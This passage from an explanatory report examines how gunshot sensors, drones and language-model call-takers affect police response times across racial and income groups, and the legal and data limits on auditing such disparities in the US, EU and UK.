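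In a 2024 draft that included some gun-related calls, Topper and Ferrazares estimated delays of about one minute in dispatch and two minutes in arrival for the most urgent calls, after adjusting for the type of call, district, date and hour. Alerts took up about 75 hours of officers' time a day across the city. Dispatch took 27 per cent longer on days when a district had relatively few officers and 14 per cent longer on other days, which supports the explanation that alerts kept officers from answering calls. The result for dispatch is more reliable than the one for arrival because dispatch times were complete, while about 45 per cent of arrival times were missing.

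ShotSpotter did speed up police responses to gunfire in Chicago and Kansas City, according to research summarized by the National Institute of Justice. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in the number of gun crime victims in Chicago. Shooting victims who got help sooner often lived in the same districts as other callers who waited longer, so a district average would combine the faster responses with the slower ones.

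Chicago turned off its ShotSpotter gunshot sensors in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that responses to the most urgent calls then became 4.2 minutes faster in beats that had had sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. Comparing the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025 avoids seasonal differences, and shows that response times fell by 2.36 minutes in beats that had had sensors and by 1.10 minutes in the others. The difference, about 1.3 minutes, is a more reasonable estimate than 4.2 of how much turning off the sensors sped up responses.

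Even that estimate is uncertain. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) criticises the mayor's use of the 4.2-minute figure, and SoundThinking, which has a commercial interest, objects that the comparison does not rigorously test cause and effect. Violent crime also fell over the period, which would have freed officers to answer calls. The earlier study's comparison of districts over time is stronger evidence that the sensors caused delays.

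Comparing areas works well for this problem because the sensors covered whole districts and delayed many kinds of call there. Much of any resulting racial disparity would therefore appear as a difference between areas.

### Drones sent to emergency calls

Chula Vista, California, began sending police drones to emergency calls in 2018. A drone may reach the scene before any officer, so a department that counts the drone's arrival as the response can report much shorter times even if officers arrive no sooner. It should therefore publish drone and officer response times separately.

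Drones also fly over people who did not call. If most flights leave from a few fixed sites, residents near those sites could have far more drones overhead than their calls would explain. Analysts can measure this reasonably well by location, because everyone under a drone's path is exposed to much the same flight. They could match flight paths to census blocks and compare the number of flights over different racial and income groups.

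### Language models as call-takers

Some American emergency centres already use AI to help sort non-emergency calls, and staff shortages make wider use attractive. A survey of 774 centres found about a quarter of dispatch positions vacant between 2019 and 2022. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 large language models ranked invented calls. Developers have since released newer versions of several of these models.

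The researchers wrote 15 pairs of call transcripts in English and Mandarin Chinese. Each pair differed only in a detail about race, gender or religious appearance. In the race tests, for example, one caller described a suspect as a Black man and the other did not mention race. Each model rated the priority of each call on a five-level scale.

The details made almost no difference when the call described violence in progress. The average change, whether up or down, was 0.015 of a priority level. In more ambiguous calls, such as those about loitering or a suspicious bag, it was 0.207.

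The direction of the change varied too. In English, describing a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar as Black raised the average priority by 0.116 of a level. But when callers said a man had followed them home, describing him as Black lowered it by 0.220, about the same as moving one call in five down a level. Averaging the two would hide much of the effect. The increase could bring more police to a Black suspect, and the decrease could leave a frightened caller waiting longer.

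Results in one language did not reliably predict those in the other. The average effect of race was about twice as large in English as in Mandarin, while the effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin. The researchers compared pairs of calls within each language, so the results do not show whether Mandarin speakers got lower priorities than English speakers. The test used written transcripts, so it could not show whether a system misunderstands callers with particular accents or dialects.

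The results are better evidence that these details can change a model's ranking than of how often they would in practice. The fifteen invented pairs cover few of the situations callers report. Each model ranked every transcript 30 times, but the repetitions used only ten different openings and closings, so they were not 30 independent tests. The average change also varied greatly between models, from 0.033 of a level for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2.

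Comparing areas could not have detected these effects, because both calls in each pair had the same location. A model might also treat the address itself as a sign of danger. Guey and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that a neighbourhood's racial makeup affected models' advice on whether to call the police about surveillance footage. A department could test for both problems by changing only the person's race, and then only the address.

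## Whether police can obtain and lawfully use race and income data

A department can test dispatch software by changing the race in an invented call, but to check how the software treats real callers, it needs to know their race and income. Most departments don't have that data, which is one reason they still compare areas. Even where a department could collect it, it may be legal to use race to measure disparities but not to decide where patrols go.

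### Which police records include race

Police mostly record race when they deal with a particular person. Arrest records include it, and the FBI's incident-based reporting system has fields for the race of victims, offenders and people arrested.

California has some of the most detailed data on stops. Its Racial and Identity Profiling Act of 2015 requires officers to report the race they perceive the stopped person to be and forbids them to ask. Officers also report where the stop happened and whether a call prompted it. In England and Wales, officers record how people they search describe their own ethnicity, and add their own perception if it differs. Analysts can use the self-described ethnicity to calculate search rates and the officers' perceptions to study officers' choices.

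A call-taker needs to know what is happening and where, and asking about race takes time in an emergency. The answer could also affect the call's priority, as the Columbus study suggests. Some requests, such as those from burglar alarms, have no caller to ask.

A force could instead link each call to the resulting crime report and get the victim's race from there. This takes little extra work, but it covers only calls that led to a report. People who gave up waiting for an officer would be left out, so a group that often gave up would appear to get faster service than it did.

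Patrol logs have a more basic problem. When a patrol car drives down a street, there is no single person whose race the officer could enter. Analysts would need to know who was on the street, and police don't record that.

### Why income is harder to find

Police almost never record income. Researchers usually substitute the area's median household income, and some use housing type, as in the New York comparison of public housing with the street. Housing type is often the better substitute because eligibility for public housing depends on income.

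The US National Crime Victimization Survey comes closest to combining all the needed data. Its interviewers ask victims about their race and household income, whether they told the police, and how long police took to arrive. But the sample is national and includes too few victims in most cities to compare groups there.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

According to the mortgage study by Chen and colleagues, US financial regulators used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race from surnames and addresses, to support a $98 million fine against a car lender. The case was controversial, partly because other researchers had found that the method exaggerated disparities.

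For police, the greater danger may be that estimating callers' group from their addresses hides disparities. Suppose half the calls from one area come from group A, whose members wait 9 minutes, and half from group B, whose members wait 14. Based on address alone, each caller is equally likely to belong to either group. Weighting the waits by these probabilities gives both groups the area's average of 11.5 minutes, just as a resident-weighted measure would.

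Surnames help if they distinguish the groups. Suppose that, judging by surname, half the callers have an 80 per cent chance of belonging to A and the rest have a 20 per cent chance. The first half waits 10 minutes on average and the second waits 13. Weighting by these probabilities gives average waits of 10.6 minutes for A and 12.4 for B, an estimated gap of 1.8 minutes. The table shows the same calculation for surnames that separate the groups better or worse.

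| Chance of belonging to A, by set of surnames | Estimated gap (true gap: 5 minutes) |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.2 |
| 80% and 20% | 1.8 |
| 95% and 5% | 4.05 |

American surnames separate Hispanic and Asian people from others much better than they separate Black people from white people. In a mixed neighbourhood, the method would therefore be weakest for comparing Black and white residents, the comparison that matters most in many American cities.

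Chen and colleagues derived the size of this error. With a large sample, the weighted average for group *u* differs from the true one by

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb{1}_u,\, Y \mid Z)\bigr]}{P(u)}$$

Here *Y* is the wait, *Z* is what the analyst knows about the caller, $\mathbb{1}_u$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and $P(u)$ is the group's share of callers. The covariance measures whether members of the group wait longer or shorter than other callers who look the same to the analyst. With addresses alone, it is −1.25 for group A in the example. Dividing by A's share of one half gives an error of 2.5 minutes, so A's estimated average is 11.5 minutes instead of 9.

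Auditors who add surnames must therefore still assume that police treat similar callers alike, which is what the audit is meant to test.

Some analysts give each person a single racial label if the estimated probability for that group passes a cut-off, and exclude everyone else. In the mortgage data, which had addresses but no surnames, raising the cut-off from 50 to 90 per cent increased the share of excluded applications from 6.5 to 63 per cent and tended to exaggerate the estimated gaps further. The lower cut-off did better only because two errors partly cancelled out, so it might do worse on other data. A police audit with a 90 per cent cut-off and no surnames would keep only callers from areas where nearly everyone belongs to one group, which is where unequal treatment of neighbours matters least.

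*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) concludes that proxies alone generally cannot identify a disparity. Suppose the area in the example has 100 calls, 50 of them from people whose surnames suggest group A. Police answer 35 of those 50 calls and 25 of the other 50 within ten minutes. Group A's rate of prompt responses could be anywhere from 20 percentage points below group B's to 60 points above it, so even fairly informative surnames would not show which group police served better.

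### Asking callers, and the risk of keeping the answers

A force can avoid most of this by asking a random sample of callers for their race and income bracket once their incidents are closed. The dispatcher never sees the answers, so they cannot affect the response. Not everyone will reply, and people who distrust the police may be the least likely to. But the force has response times for nearly all its calls, so it can check whether people who replied waited about as long as people who didn't. It would have to take care with domestic violence calls, since an abuser might see the message.

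The case against collecting such data rests on what public bodies have done with it. *Police use of AI*, an article by Cardoso (2026) for the campaign group Liberty, reports that Bristol's city council and the local police built a database covering more than 90 per cent of the population. It included mental health records, housing status and whether children received free school meals, which usually indicates a low family income. The council and police used the data to give adults and children risk scores, though an auditor could have used some of it to check whether poorer residents got worse service.

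Residents were not told, although a police ethics committee had warned in 2016 that the public must be informed. After years of use, the partners found that two of the models produced inaccurate scores and quietly shut them down. The force said it had an ethics group to review its AI systems, but a 2023 records request showed that the group had never met to discuss a model.

Published statistics can expose people too. If a beat has only four low-income Black callers in a month, their neighbours may be able to guess who they are.

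However, nobody can find or rule out a racial gap in response times without knowing the race of at least some callers. The Bristol case is a strong argument against a permanent file on every resident, but a much weaker one against a sample of survey answers held by a university or an inspector general, which could match them to response times, delete the names and publish results only for large groups.

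### Auditing by race and allocating by race in the United States

An audit by race measures gaps in police service without changing the service anyone receives, but an allocation rule that uses race changes where patrol cars are sent. Chen and colleagues note a similar distinction in lending, where regulators can use estimated race to assess a lender but nobody may use it to decide on a loan. Police could likewise use race data for audits while excluding it from the dispatch system.

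Under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications by government, which means the government must show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A plaintiff who challenges unequal effects must prove discriminatory intent under *Washington v. Davis* and *Arlington Heights* (1977). A race-blind forecast that sends most patrols to Black neighbourhoods is therefore much easier to defend in court than a plan that uses race to spread them more evenly.

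In 2023, the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Opponents of race-aware patrol can draw several arguments from that ruling. The court said equal protection cannot mean one thing for one person and something else for a person of another colour, and it found the universities' racial categories imprecise. Patrol, like admissions, also allocates a limited resource, because a car in one neighbourhood cannot be in another. A robbery victim could complain that police withdrew patrols from the area because of its residents' race.

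Defenders can reply that the universities considered each applicant's race, while a patrol plan treats everyone in an area alike. In a 2007 schools case, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that officials could consider neighbourhood demographics when choosing school sites and drawing attendance zones. He thought this was unlikely to require strict scrutiny because it did not classify each pupil by race.

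The cases on voting districts weaken this reply. Everyone in a voting district has the same representative, yet in *Miller v. Johnson* (1995) the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because race was the main reason for placing voters inside or outside a district. Wheeler's cap on the minority share of stops, the Indianapolis penalty and the Madrid model's group goals all use racial shares directly in their calculations, so a court could well apply strict scrutiny to them too. The Supreme Court has not decided a case about such a patrol rule.

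A city would face less legal risk if it used an audit to find a gap and then closed it without using race, for example by sending cars to the beats with the longest waits or giving call-takers a stricter script. It might also be able to justify using race if it could prove specific past discrimination that broke the law, since remedying such discrimination is still a compelling interest under the 2023 ruling. Proving it would probably require an audit that breaks down results by race.

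Income raises fewer legal problems than race, for which the law is the main difficulty. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that classifying people by poverty does not trigger strict scrutiny, so a city needs only a rational reason to give poorer areas more service. A court might still object if officials had chosen income to disguise the use of race. The main difficulty with using income is the lack of data.

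### The end of federal disparate-impact rules

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including many police departments. From 1966, Department of Justice regulations also banned methods that had a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) repealed the regulatory ban with immediate effect and without inviting public comment.

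The department also removed the word "effect" from its rule on where funding recipients put their facilities, a rule that could have applied to police stations. It deleted a provision that allowed and sometimes required recipients to take race-conscious action to overcome past discrimination or other barriers. That provision was the closest the regulations came to permitting race-aware allocation.

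The department argues that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination. In its view, liability for unintended effects pushes organizations to investigate their racial outcomes and then balance them by race, which the Constitution forbids. This is a serious argument against racial limits on patrol, but a weaker one against audits, because police can respond to a gap without balancing outcomes by race.

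The immediate effect on police is probably modest, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private citizens could not sue under these regulations, and the department describes its enforcement since then as "minimal and sporadic". Over four years, it made about 21,600 awards worth $19.6 billion. It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews between 2020 and 2024, and did not record how many concerned unintended effects alone.

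State law can still hold police responsible for unequal effects. JD Supra's *The Department of Justice's Final Rule Eliminates Liability for Disparate Impact Discrimination* notes that the repeal does not change state law. The neighbourhood association that sued Chicago over slow police responses relied on an Illinois statute that bans methods with discriminatory effects.

Auditing by race also remains lawful. The department kept a rule that recipients should have racial and ethnic data on who benefits from their programmes, and it still accepts disparities as evidence of intent. However, police forces now have less incentive to measure their response times by race, because the results may become evidence in a lawsuit and a force that never measures them faces less risk of federal action than before.

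The law firm Pillsbury sees a tension between the repeal and the Attorney General's July 2025 guidance, which recommended that recipients of federal funds evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. The same guidance warned against recruiting from areas chosen mainly for their racial composition, which suggests that the Justice Department might also object to patrols planned that way. In 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation made the same change to its Title VI regulations.

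### What the European Union bans

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use only a profile or an assessment of personality to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that help officers assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective facts already connect the person to it.

Forecasts about places mostly fall outside the ban because they do not assess individuals. The Act's preamble lists place of residence among the characteristics that cannot alone justify predicting that a person will commit a crime. Software that rated a man as a likely burglar solely because of his address, nationality and debts would therefore be illegal. The ban generally would not stop software from marking his street as a likely place for burglary, although either prediction might lead police to visit his home.

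Campaigners wanted a wider ban. Griff Ferris, then at Fair Trials, argued that systems aimed at areas have the same effect as those aimed at people, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*. His argument is reasonable where patrols lead to many stops. But a ban on place forecasts would not end hot spot policing, since an analyst can draw the same map by hand.

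The Act classes as high-risk any system that ranks emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, so developers of these systems must examine their data for bias. In exceptional cases, developers of high-risk systems may use data on race for this purpose if other data would not be enough. Most systems that forecast crime by place are not on the high-risk list, so their developers cannot clearly rely on this exception.

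For other uses, EU law lets police process data on racial or ethnic origin only when strictly necessary and with safeguards. Many member states do not collect such data. Spain's official population statistics record country of birth rather than race, so the Madrid model groups people by birthplace.

### The equality duty and police AI in the United Kingdom

Under the Public Sector Equality Duty in the Equality Act 2010, British public bodies, including the police, must consider how their decisions affect equality between racial groups. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A force therefore cannot meet the duty just by having no evidence of bias, which gives it a good reason to collect evidence on whether bias exists. The duty does not cover income or class, which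 are not protected characteristics under the Act.

Allocating patrols by ethnicity would be harder to defend. The Act bans direct racial discrimination, except for proportionate action to meet a group's particular needs or reduce its disadvantage.

Amnesty International's *Automated racism*, published in February 2025, found that at least 33 UK police forces had used predictive tools, including 32 that had used tools to forecast where crime would occur and 11 that had used tools to assess people. Amnesty argued that the tools learn from biased stop-and-search and intelligence data and send police back to the same poor and minority communities. It called for a ban, a public register of police systems, and a clear right to challenge decisions based on them.

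Amnesty also said that West Midlands Police had admitted its crime maps were wrong 80 per cent of the time. As in Plainfield, a low success rate alone does not show that the maps were no better than chance.

The Home Office did not respond on the record to Computer Weekly. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect police to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime, and it called hot spot patrols "the bedrock of community policing". It also acknowledged that stop and search can harm Black people in particular. It pointed to a national plan under which forces must "explain or reform" racial disparities in the use of their powers, including officer deployments as well as searches. But forces must be able to detect a disparity before they can explain or reform it, and this is harder for deployments because they record ethnicity for searches but not for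 the streets their cars patrol.

In 2022, the government rejected most of a House of Lords committee's criticisms of police algorithms, saying there were enough checks and balances. In 2026, it relies on existing law but is adding oversight. In Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), a Home Office minister promises £115 million over three years for police AI, including a national centre that will test tools for bias. The centre will also support a public registry of the tools police use, their purposes and their safeguards.

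The centre, called Police.AI, launched in June. An opinion article in The Spectator Australia argued that the government's equality commitments would hamper police use of AI. Cardoso worries instead that police will face too few constraints. She welcomes the centre but wants it to have the power to regulate, because she believes police chiefs have not kept the voluntary agreement on responsible AI they signed in 2023.

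The registry should make it easier to find out which forces use crime forecasts. It will not show whose streets they patrol more heavily or who waits longest, and the minister's answer does not require forces to record callers' ethnicity. In November, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation into technology in policing and noted that forces already use AI to sort non-emergency calls. The national centre could test this software on invented callers, but it would need ethnicity data for at least a sample of the calls to check how the software sorts real calls from people of different ethnicities.
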